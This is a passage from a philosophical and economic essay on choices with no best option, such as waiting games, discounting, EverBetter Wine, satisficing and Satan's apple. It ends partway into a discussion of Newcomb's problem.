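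Under this rule, a single payment of n at step n in the linear game is worth n/(n(n+1)), or 1/(n+1), so the agent should stop at step 1 and take the smallest payment. If stopping at step n instead yields a benefit of n at every step from n onwards, the total remaining weight is 1/n and the value is always 1. The agent then doesn't care when it stops, provided that it does. An agent that plans further ahead as it gets older may therefore still stop at the first step, or have no preference about when to stop.

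### How economists dealt with an endless future

Economists faced a similar choice when they asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving lets a nation consume more later, so if the future is endless, every generation seems to have a reason to save more. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) refused to solve this problem by giving later enjoyments less weight, which he called "ethically indefensible" and attributed to a weak imagination.

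He assumed instead that there is a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. A nation might reach Bliss or only get closer and closer to it. Many different plans would give an infinite total of enjoyment over an endless future, so Ramsey added up how far enjoyment falls short of Bliss and looked for the plan with the smallest total. Under the best plan, the rate of saving multiplied by the value of an extra pound of consumption equals the current shortfall from Bliss.

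In Ramsey's illustration, Bliss is worth 8, and a family with an income of £500 should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives it a utility of 3, which is 5 short of Bliss. At that level of spending, an extra pound adds about 1/60 to utility, and 300 × 1/60 is also 5. Ramsey recognised that this is far more than most people would save, but it is still less than the family's whole income. The family gives up some enjoyment now to approach Bliss sooner, and at some point the extra sacrifice is no longer worthwhile.

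Ramsey's nation can therefore treat all dates equally without putting off enjoyment forever. Its plans differ from those in a waiting game because it consumes while it saves, and because a good plan has a finite total shortfall. If an agent in the bounded game received the same payment every day after it stopped, stopping on day n would leave it 100/(n+1) short of 100 on every later day. The total shortfall would be infinite for every n, so Ramsey's method could not rank such plans.

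He did work out the effects of discounting later in the paper, using a rate at which an enjoyment counts half as much if it comes a hundred years later. At that rate an agent would stop the linear game in about year 144. He also noticed the inconsistency that Strotz later studied. If people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years more heavily than later ones, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people living in 2000 would compare them at the higher one.

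In a 1965 growth model in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Tjalling Koopmans found that zero is the lowest discount rate on utility per head for which a best path exists. A negative rate gives later enjoyments more weight than earlier ones, and over an endless future there would then be no utility function to maximise, according to the discussion published in the same volume.

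A planner who treats people equally can arrive at a negative discount rate. If the population grows at a constant rate and every person counts the same, later generations count for more in total because they have more members. The planner could let everyone consume the accumulated capital in one splurge, but the longer the planner waits, the more people can take part. Delay always increases the benefit, so the splurge never comes. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". An individual can reach the same position, like the donor in *The philanthropist's paradox* who refuses to discount and keeps investing money meant for charity.

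In Koopmans's model, a best path exists even when the discount rate is zero, whereas a waiting game has no best plan at that rate. Koopmans's model lacks a best path only when the rate is negative, so that later utility counts for more than earlier utility.

Economists also developed a way to compare endless streams of utility without discounting. Under the *overtaking criterion*, which HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* explains, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always at least as large. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, the running total of 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ... is ahead of that of 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, ... after every odd number of periods and behind after every even number. *Sustainable Development* (2013) calls both this criterion and Ramsey's "seriously incomplete" because they leave many reasonable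 paths unranked.

If the agent in a waiting game benefits from its payment every day, policies that stop later eventually overtake those that stop earlier. The criterion therefore gives a complete ranking, with never stopping in last place. The difficulty is that no policy is best.

### Does discounting answer the puzzle or change the agent's goal?

The strongest argument for discounting as an answer is an existence theorem in Lattimore and Hutter's paper. If an agent has finitely many actions at each step, its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and its discount weights have a finite sum, then it has a best policy in every possible environment. The designer of an artificial agent could use this to ensure that the agent never faces a waiting game that has no best stop, even without knowing which games it will meet.

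The limit on rewards is essential. If the agent discounts at 5 per cent but payments can grow without limit, someone can offer it n × e^(0.05n) for stopping in year n. After discounting, this is worth n, so the agent faces the linear game again. The same method works against any discounting rule that gives every date some weight, because the payment can grow fast enough to cancel the discount. A defender of discounting can correctly reply that nobody could fund such payments for long, but nobody could fund the original linear game forever either.

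If the discount rate represents a real danger that the game will close, the agent can keep its original goal of the largest payment and still have a reason to stop. A mortal agent that ignores this danger is making a mistake by its own standards. Ramsey thought the most serious thing his theory left out was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved. But casebash and the commenter stipulated that the game carries no such danger, so this reason to stop doesn't apply to it.

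If the discount rate represents impatience, it changes what the agent wants. Ramsey's objection to impatience concerned a whole society, and may not apply to an agent choosing for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discusses an after-dinner talk in which Ramsey seemed more tolerant of discounting. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that Ramsey was describing his personal rate in the talk and the rate appropriate for public decisions in his paper. On that view, a person may reasonably prefer a smaller payment this year to a larger one in twenty years. That doesn't mean that someone without this preference ought to acquire it, or ought to stop when someone with it would. An agent that adopted a rate of 5 per cent merely to get an answer would stop the linear game in year 20, but at 1 per cent it would stop in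 year 100. Its only grounds for choosing between these rates would be a view about when to stop, which is what it wanted the rate to provide.

Legg and Hutter suggest dropping the explicit discount and treating any preference for early rewards, and any risk of delay, as part of the environment. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant but point out that it works only if the rewards still to come eventually shrink to nothing, which they don't in a waiting game. If the rising numbers are utilities, which already include any disadvantage of delay, an agent that discounted them at 5 per cent would stop in year 20 even though year 21 was better by its own values.

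## Thought experiments in which no option is best

An agent that refuses to discount still faces choices in which no option is best. Philosophers described such choices decades before the LessWrong thread, and each of their examples differs from the waiting game in one feature.

### Wine, hell and a choice of lifespan

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, whereas ordinary fine wine eventually goes bad. He asked when we should drink it (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*). The case involves no chance, no opponent and no penalty for waiting. The problem arises whether or not the wine's quality has a ceiling, so it depends on the lack of a best time to drink, not on how good the wine can get.

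In Edward Gracely's 1988 puzzle, waiting is also painful. Ms. C is in hell, and the devil lets her play once for a place in heaven. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 tomorrow, 3/4 the day after, and so on. If she loses, she stays in hell forever. After a year, her chance is about 0.997268, and one more day would add only about 0.000007, according to Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012). But even that small increase in her chance of infinite joy requires only one more day of torment. Waiting therefore always seems worthwhile, although Gracely noted that waiting forever would defeat her purpose.

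Multiplying 0.000007 by infinity can't show that a larger chance of infinite joy is better, because a half chance already has infinite value. If losing is infinitely bad, Ms. C's expected utility is undefined, because it adds an infinite gain to an infinite loss. The puzzle requires only the weaker assumption that she would accept one more day in hell for any increase in her chance of heaven.

If the penalty for losing is finite, there is a best day to play. Suppose a loser serves another million days and then goes free. If Ms. C plays on day n, she has already spent n − 1 days in hell and has a 1/(n+1) chance of a million more, so she can expect n − 1 + 1,000,000/(n+1) days in all. That total is 500,000 if she plays on day 1 and is lowest, at 1,998, if she plays on day 999. With a penalty of 100 million days, the best day is day 9,999. Only an eternal penalty leaves her with no best day,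 so the devil's offer shows that when enough is at stake, there may be no best time to stop even though waiting does real harm.

In 2003 Chris Bertram, of the blog Crooked Timber, posed a version with coins, which *The Devil in the Details* (2003) retells. The devil tosses one coin today, two tomorrow, three the day after, and the player goes free if any coin lands heads. Nicholas Weininger, commenting on *Gambling with the devil* (2003), considered an argument that the player should never accept the gamble. He thought the argument worked if the total badness of hell grows without limit, but that a player who gradually got used to the torment might suffer only a finite amount over all eternity.

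Suppose each day in hell is 1 per cent less bad than the day before, and freedom is neither good nor bad. From any day onwards, eternity is then 100 times as bad as that day. On day 5 the player has a 1/32 chance of losing, so the expected torment from playing is 100/32, or about 3.1 times that day's torment. Waiting and playing on day 6 lowers this to about 2.5 times. On day 6, the expected torment is about 1.6 times that day's torment if the player plays and about 1.8 times if they wait one more day, so they should play. If the torment never fades, waiting another day is always worth it. Even then, it doesn't follow that the player should never play, because a player who never plays stays in hell forever, which is what the waiting was meant to avoid.

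Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case with no waiting. God offers to let you live for any finite time you choose. You answer once, so you can't procrastinate or revise your answer later. Yet whatever lifespan you name, you could have named a longer one. The difficulty therefore arises even without repeated choices, although repetition may add difficulties of its own.

### Settling for something good enough

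One answer is to drink the wine when it is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* for choosing an option that meets a set standard without looking for the best one. *We Are Optimizers* takes the usual example, the sale of a house, from the philosopher Michael Slote. An optimiser selects the best possible price, while a satisficer stops searching when an offer is good enough.

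A seller may have an ordinary reason to settle for a good enough offer, because getting further offers takes time and effort and the present buyer may lose patience. Settling is then the best choice overall, given these drawbacks. Slote defended the bolder view that a person can rationally turn down an option they know to be better simply because what they have is good enough. Only this view is relevant to the wine, since waiting another year has no drawbacks.

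Bradley (2006) argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that every version of satisficing he formulates permits an agent to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. His objection concerns ethics, but it also applies to the wine. Suppose your standard is 90, and a butler has orders to serve the bottle when it reaches 99. Satisficing lets you cancel the order and drink the wine at 90, because 90 meets your standard, even though you gain nothing by cancelling.

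Bradley says that satisficers must show that their view is needed to solve some problem, and that some version of it doesn't permit this pointless waste. EverBetter Wine looks like a good candidate for such a problem, because a maximiser has no answer there. A satisficer could try to rule out the waste by settling for less than the best only when no best option exists. They would then have to wait for the last possible year for drinking if there was one, but could otherwise drink at 90.

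In *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, casebash points out an odd result of this restriction. An agent offered either 999 or a million would be irrational to take 999. If we add every larger number as an option, no option is best, and the same agent can take 999 and count as perfectly rational, even though the million is still available and still better. It is hard to see why adding options that the agent won't take should excuse it from taking the million.

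casebash also objects that nobody can say objectively what counts as a reasonably large number. If the agent loses a million before the game begins and then stops at 1, it ends up 999,999 below where it started, when it could have ended up a million above. A satisficer can reply that a good standard would take the loss into account. But then they need some way of setting the standard, and the payments don't supply one.

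Satisficing is most plausible in the bounded game, where an agent knows the most it can lose by settling and can make that loss as small as it likes. An agent that stops at step 99 gets 99 per cent of the way from the utility of never stopping to the supremum, and this remains true if we rescale all the utilities or add a constant to them. "Within 1 per cent of the supremum" therefore has a definite meaning. The linear game has no finite supremum, so a standard of 1,000 is large or small only relative to something else the agent cares about.

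### Pollock's plans that keep improving

Pollock's later work gives a different account of "good enough". He argues that real agents can't finish comparing every possible plan, since reasoning about the world has no natural end and may keep producing better plans without limit. They have to act on the best plan they have found so far. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) argues that an agent should change its overall plan whenever the change raises the plan's expected utility. An agent with no plans compares the first one it finds with doing nothing, and adopts it if its expected utility is positive.

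*Plans And Decisions* (Pollock 2005) describes decision-making as a "non-terminating process without a precise target". Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing. A satisficer stays content with an acceptable plan, while Pollock's agent replaces it when a better one turns up.

This is sensible advice for a robot that must act while it is still thinking, but it goes badly wrong with EverBetter Wine. Suppose the owner plans to drink the bottle in year 10, which is better than having no plan. The owner then realizes that year 20 would be better, so under the rule they should switch. Before year 20 they think of year 40. Each change improves the plan, but an owner who always thinks of the next change in time never drinks the wine. Pollock's agent acts on its current plan when it *has to act*, but nothing ever forces the owner to open the bottle.

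Pollock designed the rule for agents with limited reasoning ability, and one could say that such an owner will eventually fail to think of a later year. The drinking date would then depend on a lapse of attention. A better fix is to ignore improvements below a certain size. In the bounded game, an agent that ignores gains of less than 0.01 will stop by step 9,999. This fix fails in the linear game, where an agent that ignores gains of less than 1,000 can always improve its plan by waiting another 1,000 steps.

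### Can every choice be irrational?

Roy Sorensen, in *Originless Sin* (2006), holds that if an agent has no optimal option, whatever it chooses is irrational, a conclusion other philosophers try to avoid. On his view, the agent is in a rational dilemma, a situation in which, through no earlier mistake of its own, it can't avoid doing something it ought not to do.

Pollock's work on planning contains an objection to this. He writes that a theory requiring the impossible "cannot be a correct theory of rationality", and he has in mind the demand that real agents compute a plan for every contingency. But choosing the best year to drink EverBetter Wine is impossible even for an agent with unlimited powers of thought, because no year is best. If a theory of rationality is supposed to guide action, it can't reasonably require an agent to choose an option that doesn't exist.

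Sorensen's defender can answer that "irrational" describes the option and needn't imply blame. An agent that drinks the wine in year 10 could have waited for better wine without losing anything, and we would ordinarily call that a mistake. This description seems fair, but it doesn't help the agent choose unless some irrational options are worse than others. If the theory classes drinking in year 10 and never drinking as irrational without ranking them, it treats a glass of excellent wine the same as no wine.

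casebash avoids this by ranking choices as more or less rational. A reader of the follow-up post asked whether the closest an agent can get to perfection might serve as a new standard of perfection. casebash answered that no choice is closest, since another agent could always have done a million or a billion times better, which leaves every agent infinitely far from being perfectly rational.

The last claim depends on unlimited payoffs. In the bounded game, an agent that stops at step 999 receives 99.9, and no agent can do even 0.2 per cent better. It seems harsh to call that choice irrational, and it is not infinitely far from rational on any measure based on the payments.

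Some of the strange behaviour that casebash predicts also disappears when the game has a ceiling. An agent that always names the same number X would refuse to pay more than X to enter the game, though it could profit by paying more and naming a larger number. casebash imagines reprogramming the agent to pay any price P and then name X + P. A trader can then buy back the right to play from the agent, sell it again for a billion more, and repeat this as often as they like, while the agent keeps raising the number it intends to name. In the bounded game, no agent can win back a price above 100, so these trades end.

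### Ranking the options without a best one

Arntzenius and colleagues think the question "What should I do?" has no single answer when no option is best. They ask instead how the available choices compare, and would set aside the question of which choice is rational without qualification. For example, someone who asks God for two years of life acts better than someone who asks for one, and someone who asks for three acts better still.

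If the value of a longer life increases towards a limit, they add the practical advice to "pick a large number", since a large enough number will bring the value very close to the limit. If each extra year has the same value, they can offer even this vague advice only relative to an arbitrary threshold. Their distinction matches the two versions of the waiting game exactly. An agent that follows the advice loses very little in the bounded game, but in the linear game it has only the ranking of the options to guide it.

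A ranking gives the agent no reason to pick one number over all others. Arntzenius and colleagues recognise this as a puzzle about motivation, since it is unclear what would cause someone to ask for a particular lifespan. They compare it to Buridan's ass, a donkey standing between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real donkey eats one of the bales rather than starve, so the lack of a deciding reason needn't prevent a choice.

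The comparison is only partly reassuring. The donkey loses nothing by taking the left bale, because the right one is no better, but someone who asks for a thousand years gives up a better option, 1,001 years, for no reason. The same is true of any arbitrary choice from an ever-better series. Refusing to pick would still be worse for anyone who then gets no life, no wine or no payment.

This answer ranks the never-stop policy last, and it works in all three versions of the waiting game because it uses only the order of the payments.

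### Ruling out unlimited utility, or the story itself

Some decision theorists would reject the question by requiring that a rational agent's utilities have an upper limit. This is the standard defence of expected utility theory against infinite or unbounded value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among four major challenges to the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues call bans of this kind a "craven line of retreat" and would consider them only as a last resort, because they are ad hoc and would rule out some preferences that seem perfectly coherent.

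A limit on utility can help in only one of the three thought experiments, that of Ms. C. Each day of waiting is itself a loss for her, and once the stakes are finite, that loss can outweigh the shrinking gain from waiting. A limit doesn't help with the wine or the lifespan, just as it doesn't help in the bounded game.

Several readers of casebash's follow-up post also objected that no such wine exists, and one wrote that the post had shown nothing about problems in our world. casebash accepted part of the criticism and narrowed the claim to say that perfect rationality does not exist in at least some circumstances. Outside finite problems, anyone who assumes a perfectly rational agent must first show that the problem allows one.

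That conclusion is modest and seems right. Economists and game theorists regularly assume that agents maximise utility, and the thought experiments show that this assumption is not trivially true and must be checked. They don't show that people often face a choice with no best option. Real wine, for example, eventually goes bad, so waiting longer to open a bottle isn't always better.

### A creator with no best world to make

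Philosophers of religion have long disputed a similar choice. Suppose a perfect being can create any of infinitely many worlds, and for each world there is a better one it could create. William Rowe argues, most fully in *Can God Be Free?* (2004), that if a being creates one world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. Since nothing could be morally better than a perfect being, Rowe concludes that if every world has a better alternative, no perfect being created ours.

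Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder reply in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (1994). They imagine a creator, Jove, who rules out the worlds that aren't good enough and uses a randomising device to pick one of the rest. Another creator who used the same method might end up with a better world, but only by luck, and luck doesn't make anyone morally better. Jove isn't at fault for failing to create the best world, because there isn't one, just as a mathematician isn't at fault for failing to name the largest number.

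Rowe replies that if Jove accepts any world above a certain level of goodness, another creator could insist on a higher level and would seem to be better for a reason other than luck. Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, points out that critics of three prominent arguments for atheism rely on the same strategy as the Howard-Snyders, arguing that God can't or needn't achieve the best outcome, but must and can achieve one that is good enough. A critic who uses this strategy needs an account of what counts as "good enough", as the owner of the wine does.

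The randomising device doesn't avoid the problem, because Jove would still have to choose a device, and no device is best. If the acceptable worlds form an endless list, no ordinary probability distribution gives them all the same chance, since equal chances would add up to either 0 or more than 1. Any device must therefore make some worlds more likely than others. Whatever device Jove chose, a second device that always picked the world a million places above the first one's result would give a better world every time.

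The Howard-Snyders' argument, like Russell and Isaacs's remark about blame, helps defend an agent that stops in a waiting game, but Rowe's reply limits how much it excuses. An agent that stops at step 1 of the linear game, when it could have waited for step 1,000, has accepted a standard it could easily have raised. The dispute matters much less at late steps of the bounded game, because the payoffs of two agents with standards of 99 and 99.9 can't differ by more than 1.

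Neither side's argument justifies never stopping. An agent that never stops is like a creator who keeps looking for a better world and so never creates one, although many worlds would have been better than none.

casebash's altruistic version of the number game makes the Howard-Snyders' defence less comfortable. Each unit of utility now relieves some suffering. A player names an enormous number, and the gamemaker then shows them a planet of torture victims whom a larger number would have saved. casebash notes that if failing to help is morally the same as doing harm, the player is as bad as the torturer. Since this would be true of any player, whatever number they named, casebash treats it as a reason to doubt that the two are the same when the options have no upper limit. It is still natural for the player to wish they had named a larger number, and the people on the planet could reasonably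 wish it too.

### Double Up on Heaven

These cases compare complete outcomes, such as a whole life or a glass of wine. An agent might instead judge a policy by adding up its expected utility for each day. Casper Storm Hansen's note *Double Up on Heaven* shows how this can go wrong. A person will leave hell at a random time and then spend twice as many days in heaven as they spent in hell. A day in heaven is as good as a day in hell is bad, so the person will come out ahead with probability 1. Yet their expected utility is negative on every day.

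A version with a die is easy to check. The person spends day 1 in hell and then rolls. If they roll a 1 or a 2, they go to heaven for two days and then into an endless sleep, which has a utility of 0. Otherwise they stay in hell until the end of day 3 and roll again. Later rolls come at the end of days 9, 27, 81 and so on. The winning numbers stay the same, and the stay in heaven is always twice as long as the time already spent in hell.

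| Days | Chance of being in hell | Chance of being in heaven | Expected utility of each day | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2–3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1.67 |
| 4–9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | −2/9 | −3 |
| 10–27 | 8/27 | 4/27 | −4/27 | −5.67 |
| 28–81 | 16/81 | 8/81 | −8/81 | −11 |

After day 1, the person is always twice as likely to be in hell as in heaven. The daily losses get smaller, but the periods triple in length, so the total falls without limit. Someone who adds up the days will conclude that the deal is infinitely bad.

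We can instead add up the possible afterlives. With probability 1/3 the person leaves after day 1, for a net gain of 1. With probability 2/9 they leave after day 3 and gain 3, with probability 4/27 they leave after day 9 and gain 9, and so on. These possibilities contribute 1/3, 2/3, 4/3 and so on to the expected utility. The total grows without limit, so by this calculation the same deal is infinitely good.

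Both calculations use the same days and probabilities, but they differ because the days in hell come first. At the end of day 9, the person has a 1/3 chance of having finished with a gain of 1, a 2/9 chance of having finished with a gain of 3, and a 4/9 chance of having spent all nine days in hell. The average is 1/3 + 2/3 − 4, or −3, as in the table. Those nine days in hell will earn at least eighteen in heaven, but the days in heaven all come after day 9. By the time the person could have spent them, the cases in which they are still in hell have built up an even larger debt. A day-by-day total therefore always includes a debt that is repaid only later.

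The two methods can disagree only because the average stay in hell is infinite, even though every actual stay is finite. If the person leaves on any roll except a six, the average stay is 5/3 days. Day 1 still has an expected utility of −1, but each of the next two days has 2/3 and each of the following six has 1/9. The daily figures add up to 5/3, and so do the gains from the possible afterlives. Adding up utility day by day is reliable when the total amount of good and bad at stake has a finite average. Otherwise, the answer can depend on the order in which we add.

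In the original deal, comparing whole afterlives is more convincing for a person who doesn't care when things happen. Unless they get an endless run of failures, which has probability 0, they end up with more days in heaven than in hell. If they prefer every one of those outcomes to sleeping from the start, it would be strange to refuse the deal because of a fact about each separate day.

A person who discounts the future should refuse, however low the discount rate. Exponential weights make the total finite, so the two methods of adding agree. Every day's expected utility is negative, so the weighted total is negative too. This person has added correctly. Because they give more weight to the suffering that comes first, a very long stay in hell followed by an even longer stay in heaven is a bad outcome for them.

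Even someone who does not discount the future should refuse if the afterlife closes on a known day, because the expected total is negative however distant that day is. If it never closes, they should accept. The waiting game has the opposite pattern, since continuing to the last step is the best policy for any deadline, but never stopping is the worst policy when there is none. An agent that judges an endless policy by its value under later and later deadlines can therefore accept a policy that yields nothing or refuse one that is certain to leave it better off.

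## Choosing one step at a time without commitment

An agent can rank never stopping as the worst policy and still end up following it by deciding one step at a time. At each step, waiting once more can look better than stopping, so the agent can keep waiting without ever choosing the policy as a whole.

### Trumped

Arntzenius and colleagues begin with a case of this kind, called Trumped. Donald Trump has just arrived in Purgatory. God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in hell, he can spend the next two days in heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. As he is leaving hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in heaven if he first spends another day in hell. Donald accepts for the same reason. He accepts every later offer too, and so spends eternity in hell.

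If a day in heaven counts as 1, a day in hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, leaving hell after n days gives Donald a total of 2n − n = n. Trumped is therefore the linear waiting game, except that the waiting hurts. Donald would have done better to refuse the first deal.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Donald goes wrong by judging each deal without asking which later deals he will accept. One more day in hell is a good bargain if he then leaves, but a terrible one if he keeps accepting. They add that the story leaves out facts he would need, such as what happens after he refuses. If God will return with the same deal whenever Donald is back in Purgatory, he can spend one day in hell and two in heaven, then repeat. After 300 days he will have spent 200 in heaven without needing to postpone any of them. If a refusal ends the offers, he has to pick a day to leave, and no day is best.

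Stuart Armstrong retells the story in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* and concludes that there is never a rational moment to leave for heaven. That is true only if Donald compares leaving today with leaving on some later day. If he expects that he would never leave later, he should leave today.

A second puzzle in the paper by Arntzenius and colleagues has the same flaw, but it is easier to trace. Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for a series of offers. At 12:00 the bank gives him roubles numbered 1 to 10 if he burns number 1. At 12:30 it gives him the next ten if he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. The same offer comes again at 12:45 and so on, infinitely many times before 1:00. Each offer leaves him nine roubles richer, so after 100 offers he has 900. At 1:00 he has none, because he burned each rouble at the offer with the same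 number, such as rouble 37 at the 37th offer. Given that he will accept infinitely many later offers, accepting the first gains him nothing.

### Satan's apple

Donald makes a mistake that a more careful agent could avoid. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore designed a harder case, in which the agent takes her future choices into account and still ends up badly off. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, though she keeps the pieces. Meacham (2010) specifies sizes and utilities for the case in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each piece gives Eve utility equal to its size, and expulsion gives her −10.

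| What Eve takes | Apple | Expulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first piece | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first 10 pieces | about 0.999 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| Every piece except the first | 0.5 | −10 | −9.5 |
| Every piece | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Satan considers each piece separately and argues that, whatever else Eve takes, she does better with piece 1 than without it. If she takes finitely many other pieces, piece 1 gives her more apple with no penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she loses the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra half of the apple. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so he tells her to take them all.

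Suppose Eve has to name all her pieces at once. Taking piece 1 is then *dominant*, meaning it is better whatever she does about the rest. Satan infers that she must choose a set that contains it. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this inference is safe only if the agent has finitely many complete choices, as with the party outfit and the green pants. In Eve's case, the inference would require her to take every piece, which is absurd when she could do better by taking none. Their first thesis is that an agent with infinitely many choices is not always rationally required to choose its dominant options.

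This still leaves Eve without a best set, because she can always add one more piece to a finite one. Her totals approach 1, as payments in the bounded waiting game approach 100. But unlike never stopping in that game, taking every piece is not her worst choice, because taking all but the first is worse. A ban on the worst policy therefore rules out never stopping in a waiting game, but it would still allow Eve to take every piece and be expelled from the Garden.

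Suppose that Satan offers the pieces one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. If Eve can *bind* herself, she can fix all her later choices at the start, and she can't revise them afterward. For example, she might bind herself to taking the first million pieces and no others. She is then in much the same position as when she had to make all her choices at once.

Binding has to be very reliable to help her. If she has even a 0.0000001 chance of slipping and taking each later piece, independently of the others, she is certain to take infinitely many, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. In a waiting game, the same kind of slip would help an agent that means to wait forever. If it has a 0.0000001 chance of stopping by accident at each step, it is certain to stop eventually, after ten million steps on average.

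### When one choice cannot influence the next

If Eve cannot bind herself, the right choice depends on how she thinks taking one piece will affect what she does later. She should refuse piece 1 if she is confident that taking it would cause her to take all the rest and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all.

Arntzenius and colleagues are more interested in what they call the "no influence" case, in which Eve is always sure that her present choice has no effect on later ones. She can then treat the later choices as fixed, and Satan's argument succeeds. She should take each piece in turn, even though she can foresee the outcome.

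Making a plan to stop does not help if she is free to revise it. Suppose she declares at the start that she will take a million pieces and then stop. This does not bind her when Satan offers the next one. That piece is extremely small, but it is still more apple, and taking it will not cause her to take any others, so she has a reason to abandon the plan.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an endless line of advisors in separate cubicles. Each advisor decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others decide, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every other advisor should recommend taking his own piece for the same reason, and their combined decisions get Eve expelled.

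The two main schools of decision theory may disagree here. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about, while *evidential decision theory* evaluates it by what the agent could expect on learning that he had performed it. If advisor 37 thinks that the other advisors reason as he does, refusing his piece is good evidence that they will refuse theirs. An evidential theorist would count this in favour of refusing, but Arntzenius and colleagues do not, because they are causal theorists.

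With Meacham's numbers, piece 10 is worth 1/1,024, so Eve should refuse it on evidential grounds if taking it raises her probability of expulsion by even 1 in 10,000. (This ignores the little extra apple she might also expect.) Meacham avoids the disagreement by stipulating that Eve regards her choices as evidentially independent too, so she should take every piece under both theories.

The second thesis of Arntzenius and colleagues is that agents who cannot bind themselves may end up in disaster without being irrational. They reject the compromise view that each of Eve's choices is rational but the series is not. They argue that people decide one thing at a time, so no one would ever act on a rule that applied only to whole series of choices.

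They do expect an agent to use whatever powers it has. A footnote describes Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, says "0" every time and wins nothing. If Fred could have made success more likely by forming an intention at the start to say "1", he was irrational not to form it. This limits the excuse a good deal, since most people can form intentions that have at least some effect on what they do.

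### How far the excuse covers a waiting agent

Eve can correctly predict that she will take every piece and still be ruined, because the next piece is worth taking anyway. A waiting game is different because stopping ends it, so an agent that knows it will never stop later should take the payment now.

An agent that waits forever must have expected at each step that it would probably stop later, or else it gave up a payment for nothing. In the linear version, that expectation gets harder to defend as the game goes on, because the largest risk of never stopping that would still justify waiting keeps shrinking while the agent's record of not stopping gets longer.

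Accurate foresight does not give the agent a stable plan either. Suppose it is sure that it will choose well at every later step. At step 10 it continues, because it can get at least 11 by stopping at step 11. The same reasoning applies at every step, so it never stops and gets nothing, and its belief that it would choose well was wrong. The agent cannot forecast its choices accurately and also make the best available choice at every step, including steps it would reach only if it continued. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step horizon had two policies that none of its later selves would abandon, but a perfectly patient agent in the linear game has no such policy.

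The agent has one good reason to stop at step 10, which is that it does not trust itself to stop later. Causal and evidential theorists may disagree about how much distrust is warranted. Suppose that at step 9 the agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is the sort that never stops, but would raise this to 30 per cent if it saw itself continue. In the linear version, a 10 per cent chance is enough to make stopping better at that step. A causal theorist uses the 5 per cent figure and continues, while an evidential theorist uses the 30 per cent figure and stops.

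An agent can also trust itself too much by treating any option it must not take as unavailable. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, defends the rule that one should never take an option that is worse than every other available option. He shows that this rule, combined with two others, leaves a God who cannot act irrationally with no world to create. If God must not create the worst world, creating it is not among God's options. The next world up then becomes the worst one available, so the rule forbids that too, and the same reasoning eventually rules out every world.

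The same thing would happen to a waiting agent that treated irrational policies as impossible. Once it had ruled out never stopping, stopping at step 1 would be the worst policy left. Once it had ruled that out too, stopping at step 2 would be the worst, and so on. An ordinary agent avoids this because it can still do what it should not. Never stopping remains its worst option, so the rule forbids nothing else.

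Rubio also points out that Eve can avoid expulsion if Satan doesn't hurry. If she eats one piece a day forever, she never finishes infinitely many, so she is never expelled. He calls this a pseudo-solution because going slowly doesn't help in a variant, a waiting game that he takes from *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. There, Saint Peter gives you a day in heaven for each mark you make in an endless notebook, but you have to make the marks in hell. At one mark a second, a day of writing earns about 236 years in heaven. Each extra mark is well worth making, but someone who never stops writing never leaves hell.

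### What else the excuse would cover

Meacham calls the defence offered by Arntzenius and colleagues the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

He first argues that binding must mean having extra options, as if Eve had a button marked "first hundred pieces only" that took her straight to that result. It can't mean having extra willpower, so that an agent always carries out its plans, because an agent that always follows causal decision theory will take every piece of the apple whatever it resolves to do. Refusing a piece would violate the theory.

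The principle has consequences that its supporters may not want. In Newcomb's problem, a nearly perfect predictor puts $1 million in a box if she expects you to take only that box. She leaves it empty if she expects you to also take a second box, which always holds $1,000. Causal theorists take both boxes, since their choice cannot change the contents, and usually get $1,000. Evidential theorists take one box and usually get the million, which they can use as an argument against causal theorists.

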